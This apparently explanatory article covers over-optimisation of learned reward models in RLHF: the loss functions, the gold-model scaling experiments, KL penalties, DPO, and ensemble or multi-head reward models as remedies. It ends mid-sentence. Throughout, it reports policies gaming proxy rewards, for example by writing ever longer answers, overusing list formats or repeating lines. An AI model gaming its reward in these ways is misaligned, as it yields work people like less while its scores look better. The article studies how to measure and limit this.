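# Over-optimisation of learned reward models, and multi-head reward models as a way to limit it

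## Reward models, backbones and heads

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates the response's quality. Developers of language models use it in place of human judgement, which is too slow and expensive to obtain for every response during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained, called the policy, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well. The score is only a proxy for quality, and if the policy is optimised too strongly against it, the score can keep rising while the responses get worse. This failure is called over-optimisation. One proposed remedy is a reward model with several outputs, called heads, on one shared network, each trained on a different kind of label.

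Most uses of language have no built-in reward, so the reward has to come from data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process in which the state is the text so far and an action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of one). The effect of an action is fully known, since it appends the token to the text, but the reward is not. Unlike Go, where the rules determine who won, a request for a clear explanation comes with no rule for scoring the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places RLHF within a longer training sequence that also includes imitation of example answers and, for tasks such as mathematics, reinforcement learning against answers that a program can check. Learned reward models matter most for tasks where a program can't check the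 answer.

### Preferences and the Bradley–Terry loss

For example, a prompt might ask for an explanation of why the sky is blue that a ten-year-old could follow. Response A gives three correct sentences about air scattering blue light. Response B is five paragraphs long and attributes the colour to reflection from the sea. A judge, who may be a person or another language model, reads both and prefers A. The resulting dataset entry contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, but not the judge's reason.

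The usual way to learn from such entries is the Bradley–Terry model, which converts two scores into the probability that one response beats the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. As Lambert derives, this amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

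If the model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0, the difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.693, and swapping the scores would give 1.313. The magnitude of the gradient with respect to the score difference also shrinks as A's lead grows, from 0.731 when the scores are swapped to 0.269 when A leads by one point and close to zero when it leads by five.

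The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *HelpSteer2* that the loss stays the same if one adds to both scores any quantity that depends only on the prompt, so a score of 4 on one prompt need not indicate a better response than a score of 2 on another. The scores also have no natural range. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that their best Bradley–Terry model gave scores from −33.50 to 2.654 on the responses in RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response.

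### Ratings and the squared-error loss

Annotators can also grade each response by itself. On the HelpSteer2 scale, which runs from 0 to 4, response A might receive 4 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 1 for complexity and 1 for verbosity. The reward model then needs five outputs, and training minimises the squared distance between its predictions and the ratings:

loss = Σₖ (predicted ratingₖ − given ratingₖ)².

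Predictions of 3.2, 3.5, 3.8, 1.5 and 1.0 give 0.64 + 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.25 + 0 = 1.18. Adding 100 to every prediction would now make the loss very large, because this loss depends on the level of each score as well as the differences between scores. A predicted helpfulness of 3 is therefore supposed to mean the same thing on every prompt.

Preferences are easier to give consistently than absolute ratings. In early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to make fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, so they had labellers pick the best of four responses instead. Comparisons can also capture differences too small for a five-point scale. When Wang and colleagues collected preferences on response pairs that already had HelpSteer2 ratings, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5%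 of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

A bare preference label doesn't record why one response won. In the sky example, A is both more accurate and much shorter, and the label doesn't show which difference mattered. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues argue that models trained on binary choices can mistake length for quality, because longer responses tend to be more helpful, and that a model that must also predict verbosity can tell the two apart. They offer this as an explanation for their model's good benchmark scores, which is weaker support than a direct test would be.

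Ratings and comparisons can also conflict. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both from people and from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo, and found that the ratings and the comparisons disagreed on about 60% of pairs. That figure includes pairs on which only one method produced a tie. Outright reversals were less common, at 14.2% of the human comparisons and 8.9% of the model's.

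Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, or about 0.6 and 1.3 cents each. Most of the gap arises because they submitted every pair twice, once in each order, to cancel any bias towards the first or second position. The cost per query was nearly the same. With human annotators, reliable ratings on several attributes are the expensive item.

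### What the main datasets contain

HelpSteer2 shows how much work it takes to collect attribute ratings. It holds 10,681 prompts, nearly all from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, with two responses to each. About 1,000 annotators in the United States graded the responses on the five attributes, with at least three annotators per response, and successive rounds of filtering removed roughly half of all annotations. Even after filtering, agreement varied by attribute. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Wang and colleagues report 0.791 for helpfulness but only 0.427 for complexity and 0.548 for verbosity.

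The five attributes also overlap. Correctness has a correlation of 0.943 with helpfulness, so training a head to predict both adds little to training it to predict one. Complexity and verbosity correlate only weakly with helpfulness (0.18 and 0.06), so they could give a reward model new information, but their labels are noisier.

HelpSteer2-Preference later added preference labels for the same responses, covering 7,118 pairs after those that split the annotators were removed. Wang and colleagues could then compare the two losses on matched data. Using the same 70-billion-parameter starting model, their best rating-trained model scored 93.0 on RewardBench and their best preference-trained model scored 92.7. A preference model initialised from the rating model's weights reached 93.7, a small gain that is consistent with ratings and preferences carrying complementary information. RewardBench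 measures accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, so it does not test whether a policy optimised against the reward model would exploit its errors.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 in place of human annotators. It gathered 63,967 instructions and sampled four responses to each from a pool of 17 language models. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a critique of it. The dataset has 255,864 rated responses, twelve times as many as HelpSteer2. On average across four human-labelled datasets, a reward model trained on these labels alone picked the response that people preferred 66.8% of the time.

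Many experiments use UltraFeedback as preference data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a common way to convert its scores into preference pairs, in which the highest-scored of the four responses becomes the chosen one and a random pick from the other three becomes the rejected one. But in early experiments with their own ratings, Wang and colleagues found that preferences derived from rating differences trained weaker Bradley–Terry models than preferences collected directly.

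Unified-Feedback pools pairwise preferences from many existing datasets. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) describes it as one of the largest collections of its kind. The paper's experiments train reward models on samples of 400,000 or 40,000 pairs and hold out another 8,000 for evaluation.

### Putting the score to use

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy's weights in rounds. The policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each finished response. A further network, the critic, supplies an estimate of the reward to expect. PPO raises the probability of the tokens in responses that beat the estimate, and lowers it for those that fell short, with a limit on how far one update can move the probabilities. Then the updated policy samples again. Ziegler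 and colleagues ran two million such prompt–response episodes per policy. They also subtracted a penalty from each score, so that the quantity PPO actually maximised was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)],

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and ρ the model it started as.

The average of the logarithm in that formula over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and its starting point. It is zero when the two assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. If the policy now produces response B eight times as often as the original model did, the log-ratio is 2.08, and with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers B's score of 1.0 by 0.21. Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. The most relevant here is that it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores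 are valid, although it does not correct the scores themselves.

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to each prompt, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy's weights. Experimenters usually compute the KL divergence of the selected responses' distribution from the original policy as log n − (n − 1)/n. That is 0 for n = 1, 0.64 for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64, and about 5 for n = 405, the largest value that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. The divergence therefore grows slowly, while the computation needed for sampling grows in proportion to n. Even so, selection alone can favour responses that the reward model overrates. If one response in a hundred gets an inflated score, a batch of four will contain such a response about 4% of the time, and a batch of 405 about 98% of the time.

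### One backbone, several heads

Most reward models are language models with a different last layer. A language model turns the text into a vector of numbers at each position, and its final layer maps that vector to probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, developers take the vector at the last token of the response, which can draw on everything before it, and attach a small linear layer that outputs a score. The large network below the new layer is the backbone, its vector f(x, y) holds the features, and the new layer is the head. With w for the head's weights,

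r(x, y) = w·f(x, y) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_d f_d.

Almost all of a reward model's parameters are in the backbone. Ziegler and colleagues used a language model with 774 million parameters and a feature vector of 1,280 numbers, so their head needed 1,280 weights. The head measures only how far the features lie along one direction, w, so two responses whose features differ only at right angles to w receive the same score.

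A backbone can have more than one head. In SMORM, Zhang and colleagues attach both a preference head, with weights w_S, and a rating head, whose weight matrix W_M has one column per attribute. One forward pass through the backbone computes f, and each further score takes one more dot product, whereas two separate reward models would need two full passes. The preference pairs and rated responses used for training can come from different datasets.

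During training, the gradient of each loss passes through its own head into the backbone. The preference loss pushes the features of chosen and rejected responses apart along w_S, while the rating loss moves the features so that the columns of W_M can recover the ratings. Neither head uses the other's scores. The heads influence each other only through f, which both losses change, and this influence is called mutual learning. With a frozen backbone, there would be no such influence, and each head would be a separate linear fit on the same fixed features.

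In the sky example, labels for correctness and verbosity could lead the backbone to encode B's error and B's length in different directions. The preference head could then weight the error heavily and the length very little, so a policy would gain less from padding its answers. But the heads also share the backbone's mistakes. If the backbone maps a fluent false explanation to nearly the same vector as a fluent true one, every head will give the two nearly the same score, and a policy will lose almost nothing by producing the false one. Training extra heads on the same features may therefore not make the reward harder to exploit.

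## How optimising a learned reward lowers true quality, and how to measure it

A reward model's score for a response is the response's true quality plus some error. Keeping only the highest-scoring responses therefore favours good responses, and also responses whose error happens to be large and positive. Suppose that quality and error vary independently across a policy's responses, and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A response that scores 3 then has an expected quality of only 1.5, and error makes up the rest. As Gao, Schulman and Hilton show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), expected quality in this setting is

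score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

so with an error variance of 0.25 the same score would point to a quality of 2.4.

Noise of this kind makes the score too optimistic, but it never makes quality fall. With equal variances, each extra point of score still brings half a point of quality. An actual decline needs errors of a different shape, and a small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has them. A policy gives one of three responses to a prompt:

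| Response | Probability | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward is 60% true quality and 40% some irrelevant feature that the bad response has in abundance. On the two common responses the reward gives the right order, and across random pairs of unlike responses from this policy it picks the better one 92% of the time. Best-of-n sampling, however, returns the bad response whenever it turns up among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The averages work out as follows:

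| n | Average reward | Average quality | Share of bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 | 8% |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.762 | 28% |
| 64 | 0.635 | 0.537 | 73% |
| 256 | 0.640 | 0.403 | 99% |

In the table, reward keeps rising as n increases. Quality rises at first because selection mostly replaces fair responses with good ones. It peaks at n = 4, and by n = 64 it is well below its starting value.

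The starting policy could already produce the bad response in this example. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues more generally that a proxy can be badly wrong even close to the starting policy, so distance from it is only one possible cause of error. Distance does matter when training changes the policy's weights, because the policy can then produce kinds of text that were absent from the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. A policy that learns to write ever longer answers soon leaves the range in which that was true, and the score keeps rising after quality has stopped improving. They report seeing this in other experiments, where optimised policies gave very long answers to questions that called for short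 ones.

Some reward model errors do much more damage than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed policy-gradient training (which includes PPO) in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. Errors on responses that score below the policy's initial average usually do little harm, because training makes those responses less likely anyway. Errors on very improbable responses also do little harm, but the probability below which an error is safe to ignore shrinks exponentially with training time. An error can even help if it gives a common but mediocre response too low a score, because the policy is then less likely to settle on that response.

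The size of rare errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies whether a KL penalty can protect quality when the reward is quality plus error. The answer depends on how fast the probability of an error above t shrinks as t grows. If it shrinks exponentially or faster (a light tail), the error is independent of quality, and quality itself has a light tail and no upper bound, then weakening the penalty lets the optimal policy's quality grow without limit. If the probability shrinks more slowly (a heavy tail), a policy can reach arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality. For example, suppose the starting policy produces an error above t with probability 1/t². A policy that raises this probability to 1/t gains more than 1 in average reward. The divergence it needs is 0.14 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural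 logarithms) for t = 10, and only 0.006 nats for t = 1,000.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they examined. When they searched for token sequences with extreme scores, the best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is only partly reassuring, because their guarantee for light-tailed errors also requires the errors to be independent of true quality, which they doubt holds in practice. In the three-response example, the errors are small and bounded, yet quality falls because the worst response has the largest error.

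### The gold-model experiment

Observing over-optimisation requires measuring true quality at many points during optimisation, and human judgements are too expensive to collect in such numbers. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model, the gold model, in place of human judges. Their procedure had five steps.

1. For the gold model they took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models on human preferences.
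2. A policy, which they had fine-tuned on human-written answers, generated pairs of responses to the same prompts. The response with the higher gold score became the preferred one. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which they set aside 10% for testing.
3. On the other 90,000 they trained proxy reward models of many sizes, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy. They did this with PPO, in most runs without any KL penalty, and separately with best-of-n sampling up to n = 60,000.
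5. They scored the resulting responses with both the proxy and the gold model, and plotted both scores against the KL divergence from the starting policy.

All scores were shifted so that the starting policy averaged 0, and the gold scores were scaled to a variance of 1. The proxy score rose throughout optimisation, while the gold score rose and then fell.

The pattern appears in averages over many prompts, but single prompts can look different. One example from the study used the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a 12-million-parameter proxy. At n = 10, the selected answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score (0.90) and a much lower gold score (−0.34). At n = 30,000, it was about potholes, and its gold score of 0.55 was the highest of all. Someone who checks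 a reward model by reading outputs for a few prompts could therefore conclude either that more optimisation improves quality or that it lowers it.

### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues describe the gold score R with two short formulas. Both use d = √KL, the square root of the divergence from the starting policy, and both set R(0) = 0:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

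The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to each proxy, and this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, α is the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly the returns turn negative. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very near the starting policy.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the gold score is highest at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (One figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position.) For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so the peak lies at d = exp(α/β − 1), and its height is β times that distance. With α = 1 and two values of β, the results are:

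| Method | β | d at peak | KL at peak (nats) | Gold score at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-n | 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 0.63 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.2 | 54.6 | 2,981 | 10.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 4.48 | 20.1 | 1.79 |

Doubling β halves the safe distance for best-of-n but divides it by twelve for reinforcement learning, where β appears inside an exponential. A small error in the fitted β can therefore move the predicted peak a long way, so a peak far beyond the measured range, like the one at 2,981 nats, is not a reliable forecast.

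The usual formula for the best-of-n divergence has a short derivation. Rank all the responses that the policy might give by their reward, and let u be the share that scores below a given response. For a single sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log u under that density is −1/n. Hence

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

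The roughly 5 nats at n = 405 (6.004 − 0.998) correspond to a distance d of 2.24. The best-of-n peaks in the table correspond to n ≈ 1,400 for β = 0.2 and n ≈ 12 for β = 0.4. An experiment that ran to n = 405 would go far past the peak if β were 0.4, but would show no decline if β were 0.2, because it would stop before the peak. A flat or rising gold curve up to 5 nats therefore doesn't establish that a reward model is safe to optimise further.

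The derivation assumes that no two samples are the same. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence and is accurate when repeats are unlikely. The gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the policy's most likely response. δ is usually tiny for paragraph-length answers, but the formula can be far off for one-word answers. With the three responses of the earlier example, the divergence can never exceed log(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

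Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to data they had already seen. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and those scores declined more slowly. With the data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, β fell smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all proxy sizes. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in α mainly to selection on noise, which slows the gains but never reverses them, and β mainly to the proxy's failures on unfamiliar text. On this interpretation of the fits, which they did not test separately, a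 larger reward model helps mainly because it generalises better.

More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed barely better than chance. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating old ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, close to the 0.693 of random guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered it only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 lowered it to 0.655.

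Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation in the two policies compared. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. Results from only two sizes are weak evidence about much larger policies.

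Values on the horizontal axis can't be compared between PPO and best-of-n, because PPO needed a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving away from the initial policy sooner. But the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect on it as stopping the run early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They warn that the finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

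A penalty might have so little effect on the frontier because it limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes in a study of rewards from automatic checkers. The penalty keeps bad behaviour rare only if that behaviour was rare to begin with and the permitted divergence is small. In the three-response example, a divergence of one nat is enough to raise the bad response from 2% to about 43%.

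Later comparisons have been more favourable to the KL penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it worked reasonably well, but a penalty on the size of the reward's gradient worked better overall. The gradient penalty steers the policy towards regions where small changes to its weights barely change the reward. Its advantage was clearest with the less accurate reward models.

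Another way to handle a proxy that fails on unfamiliar text is to retrain it on the text the policy now produces. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting a run of length d into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd log k. With β = 0.4, d = 4 and four rounds, the gain is 2.2, which is more than the peak score in the table above. These assumptions are optimistic, and Gao and colleagues did not test them. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) found that retraining can reinforce a flaw in the reward model when the policy's outputs, which become the new training data, already exploit it. In their small-scale experiments, this was most likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent true quality.

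### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. Their model treats the gold scores of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The policy may move at most K nats from its starting point, and the preference data consist of M comparisons. A share p of all possible responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that the expected gain in gold score is at most

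σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

and that a suitable choice of comparisons and proxy attains a gain of the same order.

One term in the minimum comes from the limit on how far the policy can move. A policy that can move only K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), even if the gold scores are known exactly. This matches the growth in proportion to d that Gao and colleagues saw early in optimisation. The other term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data give no information about any others. The best of N independent normal draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so no method can use the data to gain more than that.

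K should therefore grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one allows divergence based on differences that the data cannot support. If p is 0.001, 30,000 comparisons support about 3.4 nats and 300,000 support about 5.7. Ten times as much data adds log 10, or 2.3 nats, whatever p is, which is useful because p is a stylised quantity that nobody knows for a real dataset. The rule gives the change to make to a working budget when the dataset grows, but it does not give the first budget. The bound also does not give how steeply quality would fall beyond it.

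Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased M from 600 to 300,000, and for each proxy recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. Lines in √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%, respectively, so the returns to data clearly diminish fast. But a line in log M explained 99.0%, which was not significantly different from the fit in √(log M). The fit in √(log M) was significantly better only with the two larger proxies and noise-free labels.

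The experiment doesn't show what more comparisons on the same prompts would do, because every prompt contributed 300 comparisons and M grew only with the number of prompts. It used best-of-n and reweighting of sampled responses for the optimisation, without training a policy. The fits describe how the height of the peak changes as data grow, which is a less direct test of the rule for choosing K. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and policy training to future work.

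### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

If the trouble comes from a flawed reward model, one might hope to avoid it by not training one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. With π for the policy and ρ for the starting model, as before, its loss is

−log σ(β log [π(chosen)/ρ(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected)/ρ(rejected)]),

where β now controls how far the policy may move. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π/ρ) in the place of the score, so the policy serves as its own reward model.

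Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether training a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, avoids over-optimisation. They trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace the outer function of the loss. They used seven values of β, which sets the strength of the constraint, to produce a range of divergences. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the dataset's reference summary, instead of using a gold score. Under all three losses, this win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Runs with a loose constraint did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest policy was affected most, and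 IPO was the least affected of the three methods.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well. The humped shape is therefore better established than either equation, at least for these methods.

Rafailov and colleagues also explain how a policy can wrongly favour responses that are absent from its data. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C, all equally likely under the starting model, and the dataset might have two conflicting entries, where A is preferred to B in one and B to A in the other. The loss is minimised whenever A and B have equal probability. A policy that gives them 0.5 each achieves this, but so does one that gives them 0.01 each and the remaining 0.98 to C, which is not in the data.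 Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so they allow many such solutions. In a toy version of the problem with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability onto unseen responses.

So the cause is learning from a limited set of preferences, whether or not a separate reward model is trained. Dropping the reward model therefore doesn't solve the problem. Making better use of the labels is a sensible remedy to try, which is mildly encouraging for the design of reward models.

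### What a gold model cannot show

All of these experiments use a learned model in place of people. Gao and colleagues state that their method measures only the mismatch between proxy and gold. It does not measure the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. For example, labellers may prefer an answer that merely looks right. A gold model trained on their choices will have the same preference, and a proxy trained on the gold model's choices will learn it as part of the target.

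For example, suppose the gold score is quality plus an error it shares with the proxy score, and the proxy score also has an error of its own. Quality and the two errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and the variance is 1 for quality and 0.5 for each error. Among responses with a proxy score of 2, the average gold score is 1.5 and the average quality is 1.0. An experimenter comparing the two scores would measure a shortfall of 0.5, but quality actually falls short of the proxy score by 1.0. If the shared error favoured long answers, the gold score could keep rising while a policy padded its text and people liked the results less and less.

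Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies against language-model judges that compare two stories and write out a verdict. They measured quality with a gold model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes. This measure is uncertain, since the gold model agreed with the votes on only 79% of held-out story pairs. The judges that supplied the training signal were smaller Qwen3 models trained on the gold model's labels. Some reasoned before answering and others gave only a verdict. By the gold model's ratings, training against the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons.

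The gold model was itself a verdict-only judge, so some of that advantage might reflect shared preferences. Raychev and colleagues gave a different, larger model 80 pairs of stories, each with one story from a policy on either side. It preferred the story from the verdict-only side 42 times, close to the 40 expected by chance. This second judge also came from the Qwen3 family, and the sample was small, so the check neither confirms nor refutes the original ranking. They also found that, in one setting, 94% of the outputs from the policy's highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line, so a high gold score evidently did not rule out repetition that few readers would want.

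Gold models remain useful for comparing reward models under equal conditions, and a falling gold score is a good reason to stop optimising. A rising score is weaker evidence that quality is improving, especially when the gold model is similar to the proxy. Aouad and colleagues paired a Llama-based gold model with Qwen3 proxies, which makes shared errors less likely than in a single-family experiment, although the proxies still learned from the gold model's labels. Shared errors are also a risk when GPT-4 supplies the ratings for training a reward model, as in UltraFeedback, and then judges the policy trained with that reward model. The policy can score well by producing responses that GPT-4 rates more highly than people would, and only human judgements of the optimised responses would reveal this.

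## Several preference heads on one backbone as a cheap ensemble

In the simplest reward model with several heads, every head learns to predict the same preference labels, and the heads differ only in their random initial weights. If one head scores a response too high and the others do not, their disagreement is a sign that the score is unreliable, and a developer can lower the reward for that response before a policy learns to exploit the error. This method takes less compute than the older ensemble method, in which several complete reward models score every response.

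### Ensembles of complete reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested ensembles with a gold-model experiment like that of Gao and colleagues. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold model had 7 billion. Each ensemble usually had five proxy reward models, fine-tuned from one pretrained model on the same data and differing only in the starting weights of the head and the order of the training examples. In one version of the data, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

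They compared three ways to turn the members' scores into one reward: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance among members. The choice can change which response wins. For example, three members might score two responses as follows (with λ = 0.5):

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2.0, 1.8, 0.4 | 1.40 | 0.4 | 1.15 |
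| D | 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 | 1.20 | 1.1 | 1.20 |

The mean favours C, although one member gives it a very low score. The other two rules favour D.

With proxy reward models of 44 million parameters and best-of-n up to n = 12,500 (about 8.4 nats), the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% with the noisy labels. Neither taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores nor penalising their variance led to visible over-optimisation in these runs, but taking the mean did when labels were noisy.

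PPO was harder to control. Taking the minimum or penalising variance reduced over-optimisation, and Coste and colleagues eliminated it by adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which had almost no effect on the gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to stop the gold score from declining, and the policy then improved much less. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member usually added little.

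Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are versions of one formula. They treat the reward as uncertain and let an imaginary adversary shift its distribution towards low values, at a cost of β per nat of KL divergence. The worst case is then

pessimistic reward = −β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where E averages over the members' scores r. A very large β makes the shift too expensive and gives the mean, while β close to zero gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. That approximation can fail badly when β is small. For response C and β = 0.1, the exact formula gives 0.51, but the approximation gives 1.4 − 0.76/0.2 = −2.4 (0.76 is the sample variance), far below any member's score.

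A small ensemble also gives a poor estimate of how much its members disagree. Hahami and colleagues note that, for normally distributed scores, the variance estimate from k members has a relative error of √(2/(k − 1)). This is 71% for five members and 100% for three.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, judged ensembles less favourably. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each version five times, giving 25 reward models per size and task. These models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data but disagreed when used to select among many responses. On summaries of Reddit posts, two of the largest models (3 billion parameters) chose the same best summary out of 16 in 57% of cases if they shared a pretraining run, and in 40% if they did not.

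More diverse ensembles performed better. With best-of-64 on the same task, a single 3-billion-parameter reward model selected summaries that beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90.0%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so these figures may be too high, although the ensembles also scored higher under a separately trained judge. Taking the minimum score instead of the mean was usually no better, and gave 88.3% with different pretraining seeds.

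Even the most diverse ensembles had flaws that a policy could exploit. When Eisenstein and colleagues used PPO to train an assistant against one, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Policies rewarded for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, while other summaries doubled in length. The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements, so differences between their scores didn't reveal the problem.

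### Three heads in place of three models

An ensemble of five reward models needs roughly five times the memory and computation of one. Sharing the backbone removes nearly all of the extra memory and computation.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, tested this design with three linear heads. Their reward was the lowest of the three scores:

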